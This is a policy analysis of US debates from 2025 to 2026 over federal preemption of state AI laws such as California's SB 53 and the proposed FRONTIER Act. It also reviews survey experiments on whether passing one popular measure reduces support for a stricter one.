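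Senator Ted Cruz was the TAKE IT DOWN Act's lead sponsor and then led the Senate campaign for the moratorium on state AI laws. His record counts against the idea that legislators who start with deepfakes move on to frontier models. It is weaker evidence that deepfake laws substitute for frontier-model rules, because he favored light regulation of AI before he took up deepfakes.

### The compromise that Blackburn abandoned

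The Senate version of the moratorium would have bound only states that accepted new federal broadband funds. On 29 June 2025, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. They shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

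Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. She said the text could let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives, and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Critics had focused on the burden test. Almost any rule that makes a chatbot safer for children burdens the company that runs it, so states might have had to defend each exempt law in court.

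On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Many Republicans also objected for reasons that had little to do with children. For example, seventeen Republican governors had asked the Senate to leave states free to regulate AI.

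Still, Blackburn's withdrawal is the best evidence that concern about child safety protected frontier-model rules. Cruz had offered her exceptions for the causes she cared about most, and she rejected them as too weak. A week after the vote, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to regulate frontier models. If the compromise had passed, California would have had to choose between enforcing that law and taking its share of the broadband money.

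But Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle. She opposed it until Congress had protected children, which implied that she might accept it afterwards.

### What the December 2025 order exempts

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An order cannot repeal state laws, so it works through five other routes:

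- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws. States with a listed law lose access to some broadband money, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
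- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers must draft legislation to preempt state laws that conflict with the order.

The order's child-safety exception applies only to the draft legislation, which may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state child-safety laws. The order does not shield those laws from the task force or the funding conditions. Its other named exceptions cover data centers and state governments' own use of AI. It names no exception for laws on election deepfakes or sexual deepfakes of adults.

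SB 53 is vulnerable through all of these routes except the Federal Trade Commission's, which does not apply because SB 53 does not require models to alter their outputs. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it requires developers to make disclosures. A federal reporting standard would also overlap with much of SB 53.

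Some who spoke for parents opposed the executive order despite its child-safety exception. In *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, PACT calls the order "a gift to Big Tech and an insult to parents". Futurism warned that it endangered numerous state rules protecting children. Both objected to the whole order, which is consistent with the view that concern for child safety strengthens opposition to preemption.

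Some of the order's supporters disagreed with it about which state laws were acceptable. The America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* praised the order but recommended separating protections "such as child safety and transparency" from what it called Colorado-style ideological mandates. This approach might have left SB 53 in place, since it is largely a transparency law.

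Colorado's 2024 AI law was also an early target in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

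### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that would let states keep enforcing generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. States also could not penalize developers when other people used their models to break the law.

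The framework comes closest of all the federal proposals to sparing harm laws while overriding frontier-model rules. It would almost certainly override SB 53, which regulates developers, but it would leave in place California's extension of child pornography law to AI-generated images.

The framework's exception may be narrower than the one in the December order. The order refers to "child safety protections" of any kind, while the framework protects "generally applicable" laws. A law written specifically for companion chatbots, such as SB 243, might not qualify, so parents' groups that had just won chatbot laws would have had good reason to keep opposing preemption.

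### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal frontier-model rules in return. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these rules covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, which also appear in California's SB 813.

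Neither the draft's origins nor its timing suggests that child-safety laws prompted it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed its frontier-model rule, SB 315. If IAPP is right, state frontier-model rules had created demand for a federal one.

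Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would override those state laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought it could preempt all three, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's. DLA Piper's reading is more plausible, because Trahan's office later named the three laws as targets of the bill that replaced the draft.

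Opponents of the draft cited child safety in defending state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Examiner that the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption, partly because states already did "far more for Americans on issues like child safety", according to ArcaMax. So an organization worried about advanced AI was relying on the popularity of children's laws to keep states free to regulate.

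State legislators also opposed the three-year freeze. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter warning that the technology industry would use the provision to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, the author of Utah's failed bill on child safety and frontier models.

In these statements, children's advocates generally opposed preemption as a whole, not just preemption of their own laws, as Common Sense Media did in 2025 and PACT did after the December order. But they argued for the interests of children and families, not for the value of frontier-model rules. SB 53 benefited because the advocates didn't trust the exceptions to protect children's laws. A well-drafted exception could remove that benefit.

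### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a much clearer exception. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and incident reports.

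States could still pass laws to protect minors from harms from the use of AI, including laws on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. They could also regulate how people and businesses use AI, as long as they did not impose duties on developers over how they build, test or release models.

Most of the near-term harm laws discussed so far would survive. SB 926 punishes people who distribute sexual deepfakes, so it regulates use. SB 243 and SB 1119 protect minors, and SB 1119 would keep its independent audits because they do not concern catastrophic risk. Laws that apply to people who make or share election deepfakes would also survive, though courts could strike them down on free-speech grounds, as happened to California's AB 2839.

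SB 53 would lose its requirements for published frameworks, release reports and incident reports. Its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster would probably remain, because neither falls within the three areas. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of its targets.

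Utah's HB 286 covers both child protection and catastrophic risks. Under the federal bill, Utah could require a chatbot company to publish a child protection plan, but not a plan for catastrophic risks. Parents' groups would then have less reason to campaign for a frontier-model rule than they had with HB 286.

The bill's three preempted areas do not include bans on releasing dangerous models, although such a ban would burden developers far more than a requirement to publish a report. As written, the bill overrides the milder rules that states have adopted but not the strict one that California and New York dropped. A court might still find that such a ban conflicted with the federal law.

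### What the federal bill offers in return

Taken alone, the preemption clause looks like substitution. Taken as a whole, the bill would replace the state frontier-model rules with a stricter federal one. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. These incidents include loss of control over a model.
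- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An independent auditor must check every year that they follow it.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

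The verification organization would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power SB 53 does not give California's officials. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of risk. A developer that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

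Several advocates of frontier-model rules therefore welcomed a bill that would override state versions of those rules. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, considers it meaningfully better than the June draft. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This is reasonable because the Commerce Department would first have to write rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and licensing rules for verification organizations. A sponsor's collection of praise naturally leaves out opponents, but these organizations would be expected to object if the bill simply gave up frontier rules.

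In 2025, Cruz offered exceptions, including one for children's laws, to get senators to accept fewer AI rules. Obernolte and Trahan's exception instead keeps children's laws out of a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should regulate frontier developers. It could still divide the bill's opponents, but if the bill passed, the country would have more frontier regulation than before.

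### Children's laws as the price of preemption

By the end of June 2026, Senator Blackburn was reportedly leading negotiations on a more direct trade, which would limit state AI regulation in return for a package of federal laws, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*. The package could include KOSA, the App Store Accountability Act, and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, cites a Politico report that the White House was working with Blackburn.

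This is the strongest evidence in federal politics that harm laws can be traded for weaker AI rules elsewhere. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal had sunk the moratorium, was now negotiating something similar but asking for more in return. Her position had changed less than it seems, because in 2025 she had named KOSA as a condition for preemption. The contents list of her office's draft AI bill also includes a section on preemption. How much this would weaken frontier-model rules depends on the drafting, since limits on state AI regulation might cover SB 53, state chatbot laws or both.

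The House had meanwhile passed its own children's bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combines 14 proposals, including rules for AI chatbots. The fight over it suggests why the Senate trade was difficult. The bill's first version would have overridden state laws on similar subjects. After state attorneys general, legislators and safety advocates criticized it, the House committee's leaders rewrote the clause so that stricter state laws would remain in force. The Center for Democracy and Technology called the result "appropriately narrow", according to Mondaq's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

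The House passed the bill on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The bill lacks the "duty of care" in the Senate's version of KOSA, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and suicide. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA with Blackburn, called the House bill "dead in the Senate", according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*.

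Trading children's protections for preemption works only if the lawmakers who want those protections agree on what is enough. Blumenthal and Blackburn would not accept the House's weaker protections even in a bill that left stricter state laws alone, so they were unlikely to accept them in exchange for preemption. This disagreement has so far protected SB 53, though perhaps only until Congress agrees on a children's bill.

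Congress also hasn't passed popular harm bills as easily as the votes on the TAKE IT DOWN Act might suggest. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that a bill allowing victims of sexual deepfakes to sue passed the Senate in January 2026, but that the House had not taken it up by 17 November. Another bill would let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, were relying on the annual defense bill to pass it before the session ended. It is therefore hard to attribute federal inaction on frontier models to the passage of many new harm laws.

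### The position in December 2026

The table shows what the main proposals would do to each kind of state law.

| Proposal | Harm laws that survive | Effect on state frontier-model rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Blackburn moratorium, June 2025 | Child safety and likeness laws, unless they burden AI unduly | No enforcement for five years in states that take the money | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
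| Executive order, December 2025 | Child-safety laws, but only in the draft legislation | Lawsuits, funding conditions and a possible federal disclosure standard | Issued, but cannot repeal state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Generally applicable child-protection laws | Overridden, because states could not regulate AI development | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Disputed | Probably overridden for three years, with federal rules in return | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
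| Senate trade, reported June 2026 | Depends on the drafting, with new federal laws on children and likenesses | Depends on the drafting | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws protecting minors and laws on the use of AI | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties overridden, with stricter federal rules in return | Not enacted, and under revision |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | No change announced | Only weaker rules overridden | Full text not released |

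In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choices. The question combined AI with data centers, which many voters dislike for local reasons, so the result does not show that most voters care about frontier-model rules.

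On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. She also planned to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without him.

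The revised House children's bill had used the same kind of floor five months earlier. Trahan may have borrowed the idea, which would be slight evidence of momentum. But federal floors are common in American law, and her party had just won the House, so she no longer needed to offer as much to pass a bill there.

A federal floor would let Illinois keep an audit rule stricter than the federal one. It would also raise the question of how to compare laws that are strict in different provisions. New York's law, for instance, has a shorter general deadline for incident reports than California's but about the same maximum fine for a first violation. If a court compared whole laws, a state could lose a strict provision because the rest of its law was lenient.

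The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September could in principle have reduced demand for any of these bills. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to press reports at the time. It covers the same subject as a frontier-model rule, so it is a closer substitute for one than any deepfake law is, but there is little sign that it reduced demand. Within two months, California's experts had recommended mandatory testing and Trahan had strengthened her bill. Trump can still cite the accord if Congress sends him a binding law he does not want.

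At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia said states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in a similar way. But Fiefia opposed broad preemption and a three-year freeze, and he planned to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah. Although he supports this division, he evidently doesn't want states to withdraw before Congress has acted.

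Congress is unlikely to act quickly. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. SB 53 remains in force in the meantime, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January.

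## Experiments on whether one measure lowers support for another

Newsom's record can't show what he would have done without the harm laws, but researchers can partly answer the same question for voters with survey experiments. They give a randomly chosen group of respondents information that the rest don't get, and attribute any difference in the two groups' answers to that information.

### Stories about catastrophe

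In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the Distraction Argument, the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short introductions, while a control group read nothing.

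The existential-risk stories raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of the existential-risk stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result just missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

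In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to argue more broadly that people should generally assume it is false that one worry about AI distracts from another.

These experiments test the opposite direction from the substitution hypothesis, namely whether talk of catastrophe affects concern about present harms. One group read only about immediate risks, but the regressions reported in the article cover the existential-risk stories.

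The second gap is that people's concern about a risk does not show whether they would support a law after another has passed. Someone can remain very worried about catastrophe and still think the legislature has done enough about AI for now. The second experiment also measured support for AI governance and policies, but the article does not report the results, and the participants had read about dangers rather than about a new law.

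### Offering an easier policy

Climate researchers have come closer to testing substitution. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Half could only accept or reject the tax. The other half could also adopt a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forcing them. Under this nudge, electricity companies would enroll households in a renewable-energy plan by default but let them opt out.

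In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both. The table shows the results of all six experiments. In the last three, everyone decided on both policies and the researchers varied the order. The retirement versions of experiments 3A and 3B replaced the carbon tax with an expansion of the social security tax, and the green nudge with automatic enrollment in a pension plan.

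| Experiment | Comparison | Support for the tax | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Tax alone, or with green nudge | 70% fell to 55% | Yes |
| 1B, costs played down | Tax alone, or with green nudge | 72% fell to 63% | No |
| 1B, costs stressed | Tax alone, or with green nudge | 46% fell to 38% | No |
| 2, related nudge | Tax alone, or with green nudge | 45% fell to 26% | Yes |
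| 2, unrelated nudge | Tax alone, or with retirement nudge | 44% both times | No |
| 3A, environment | Tax first, or nudge first | 61% fell to 43% | Yes |
| 3A, retirement | Tax first, or nudge first | 59% fell to 41% | Yes |
| 3B, environment | Tax first, or nudge first | 76% fell to 59% | Yes |
| 3B, retirement | Tax first, or nudge first | 64% fell to 54% | No |
| 4 | Tax first, or nudge first | 70% fell to 60% | No |

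Pooling the environmental experiments, Hagmann and colleagues estimate that deciding on the nudge first lowered support for the tax by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but not trivial effect. Deciding on the tax first did not lower support for the nudge.

Experiment 3A most resembles the situation of a governor who signs a popular law before considering a harder one. Among participants who decided on the green nudge first, more than 80% adopted it, and support for the tax was 18 points lower than among those who considered the tax first. However, the choices were hypothetical and took only a few minutes.

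In experiment 4, the researchers also removed the effect with two different messages. Some participants learned before deciding on the tax that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 72% of them supported the tax. Others learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73% of them supported the tax. Neither message reduced support for the nudge. Advocates of a frontier-model rule could likewise point out that a deepfake law does nothing about catastrophic risk, without attacking the deepfake law.

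Experiment 2 is the most relevant to AI laws because it found that a retirement nudge did not reduce support for a carbon tax. A deepfake law should therefore reduce support for a frontier-model rule only if people think the two address the same problem. Hoes and Gilardi provide some evidence that people don't. Their factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to move together, placed existential and immediate AI risks in separate groups. On that evidence, a deepfake law is more like the retirement nudge than the green nudge.

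The green nudge is more like a milder law on the same danger, such as SB 243 compared with AB 1064 or SB 53 compared with the original RAISE Act, than like a deepfake law. But people who know little about deepfake laws or frontier-model rules may think of both as "AI regulation", in which case a deepfake law could still reduce demand for frontier-model rules.

The comparison with a carbon tax is also imperfect because a carbon tax raises people's own bills, whereas the direct costs of a frontier-model rule fall on a few large companies. The Harvard economist Stantcheva and her coauthors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that the main influences on support for climate policies were people's beliefs about whether a policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect poorer households and how it would affect their own household. If people turn to the easy policy to avoid paying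 for the hard one, they have less reason to do so when companies pay instead.

### A sense of having done enough

People might also withdraw support because they feel the problem is already being dealt with. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel tested this in Japan, where the government had urged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He surveyed about 12,000 people and asked half of them to check off the energy-saving actions they had taken, according to Stanford News' *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017). The survey took place roughly four years after the campaign, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

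People who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a tax increase on carbon emissions. Werfel later sent checklists to about 200 people who had not received one the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. Werfel also tested whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive.

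A single deepfake law might be comparable to the one easy action, and the long list of signed laws in Newsom's 2024 press release to the full checklist. But the Japanese respondents were thinking about their own efforts. A voter who hears that the governor signed 17 bills has made no effort and may not feel the same satisfaction.

*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) also found crowding out, in a similar experiment in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, the 1,846 respondents owned "lifestyle blocks", or small rural properties. Some first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. Reading this made them less supportive of climate policy for agriculture, but was less likely to reduce support for policies to protect wildlife. This fits the American finding that a measure mainly reduces support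 for other measures against the same problem.

Other researchers found crowding out much less often. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that researchers described the policy as costing individuals rather than industry. Frontier-model rules mostly impose costs on industry, which is another reason to expect less crowding out than in Hagmann's experiments.

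### Company pledges and a failed replication

Voluntary promises by companies are another mild measure that might replace a strict one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict government regulation when they learned of fairly modest voluntary environmental programs. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

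Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) found much less crowding out in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people in total, using real company pledges and the kinds of rules legislators were debating. Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from an insecticide raised support for regulating it by about 3 points out of 100.

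They also repeated the test in which a whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than two points. With a larger sample and more realistic materials, the effect was much smaller than Malhotra and colleagues' result suggests, at least among ordinary voters.

Kim and colleagues' explanation for the small effects also applies to AI laws. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support. A deepfake law could similarly persuade some voters that legislators have dealt with AI and others that regulating AI is feasible. If the two effects were about equal, average support would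 hardly change even though the law had changed many people's minds.

### Early measures that build support

Researchers who study policy sequencing ask when an early measure makes a stricter one easier to pass. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the first climate policies face powerful opponents and have no strong interest groups behind them, so governments should choose early measures that create new supporters or win over existing groups. For example, solar panel subsidies create installers and manufacturers who profit from further climate policy and can lobby for it.

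This theory is about organized interests as much as public opinion. Montfort and colleagues (2023) wrote that there was little systematic evidence on how sequencing affects public support. In a conjoint experiment in Switzerland, they asked voters to evaluate policy packages with randomly varied features. Their work suggests that starting with policies that bring benefits could broaden support for higher carbon prices later.

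Sequencing works when the first law supports an industry that would also profit from the next, and most near-term harm laws don't do this. No industry would profit if legislators followed SB 926, the sexual-deepfake law, with a frontier-model rule. SB 1119 comes closer, because the auditors who check children's chatbots would also gain from mandatory audits of frontier models. Voters who see a harm law work might also trust the state to regulate AI, but a law that a court blocks soon after its passage, as happened to AB 2839, could reduce that trust.

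How politicians present an early measure may also matter. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing green behavior as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Assemblymember Bores described SB 53 similarly. By contrast, a governor who presents a package of harm laws as the most comprehensive in the nation encourages people to think the work is largely finished.

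### Do the same people want both?

Polls can show whether people who support deepfake, election and child-safety laws also favor frontier-model rules. If they do, the two causes can share a coalition. But asking the same people about both does not test whether passing one lowers support for the other, since someone who supports both today might lose interest in frontier-model rules once the other laws have passed. A general distrust of technology companies could also make support for the two rise together.

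*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered American voters on 18 AI risks, from bias and lost privacy to the collapse of civilization. The Transformative Futures Institute, a nonprofit where several of the authors worked, funded the survey. Voters thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage if they occurred. Those who thought a catastrophe was likely also tended to think a financial meltdown was likely, so worries about near and distant dangers overlapped at least partly.

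The survey is from an earlier stage of the debate, and people were asked to rate risks, not whether they wanted a particular bill. More than half of the voters thought international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and nongovernmental groups should manage the risks of advanced AI, while about a quarter chose technology companies. Their wariness of national governments suggests that people who worry about catastrophe won't necessarily support a state or federal frontier-model rule.

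Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI's dangers on 1,063 people to find out how to engage the public in AI governance. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people. The results help explain why legislators find it easier to win support for child-safety laws. They do not show whether someone who responds to a message about children would then campaign for audits of frontier models or would be content with a chatbot law.

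### Why opinion may matter less than officials and organized groups

A small change in public support may not affect whether a frontier bill passes. If support for a rule fell from 65% to 60%, most voters would still want it, and few would base their vote on it. The main decisions in California and Utah involved much smaller groups, such as the governor's office, industry negotiators and White House officials.

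But officials may show the same effects as voters. In experiment 3B, Hagmann and colleagues surveyed 641 alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom said a current or past job involved influencing policy. Support for the carbon tax was 17 points lower among those who considered the nudge first. Among alumni with policy experience, the effect was significant in both the environmental and retirement versions. Together with Malhotra and colleagues' results for officials and activists, this is the best experimental reason to take substitution seriously, because people like these write bills and campaign for them.

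But real officials also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and advocacy groups, and Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that the legislative process might limit the effect they found. Kim and colleagues say their studies cannot show whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible to regulators or lead activists to campaign for different things. Committee records are better evidence of what activists campaign for, and they show that several children's groups kept supporting wider AI rules after winning laws of their own.

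### A direct test

None of these experiments tested whether telling people that a deepfake or chatbot law has passed changes their support for a frontier-model rule. Researchers could do this cheaply and without deceiving anyone, because nearly all states already have laws on sexual deepfakes. They would tell a random half of respondents in those states about their state's law and give the other half an unrelated text of similar length. Everyone would then read about a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits, along with the main arguments for and against it.

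To measure the pressure on a governor, researchers should ask people whether they support the bill, how much they would disapprove of a veto, and whether they would write to their legislator. At the end, they should also ask whether respondents think their state has a deepfake law. If most of the control group already assumes it does, the experiment has given the treatment group little new information.

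The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the more participants they need. Suppose 60% of the control group supports the frontier bill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,530 people in each group. Detecting a 15-point fall, like the one in Hagmann and colleagues' first experiment, would require only about 170 people per group, while detecting a three-point fall would require about 4,200 per group.

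Five points is a sensible effect size to aim to detect, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest that effects may be much smaller than the early climate experiments implied. With a sample of 350 people, researchers could easily miss an effect that small and might wrongly conclude that harm laws make no difference.

The experiment would be more informative with a third group that learns about a mild measure on the same danger as the frontier bill, such as a state study of AI threats to infrastructure like the one in SB 896. If Hagmann and colleagues' second experiment is a good guide, learning about the study should reduce support for the bill more than learning about the deepfake law does. The three groups would need about 4,600 people in total to detect a five-point difference between any two.

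The researchers should also interview the same people again several months later. In an American experiment with 2,688 people, Fang and Innocenti found that videos about a carbon tax increased support at first, but most of the gain later faded (*Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*). If a deepfake law reduces support for frontier-model rules for only a week, the drop matters only if the governor decides on the frontier bill that week, as Newsom nearly did in 2024. If a third of participants were likely to drop out before the second interview, the researchers would need to recruit about 6,900 people.

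The same experiment with legislators, their staff and other officials would be more relevant to what governments do, but it would be harder to run. Hagmann and colleagues' survey of alumni had 641 participants. With that many people divided into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.
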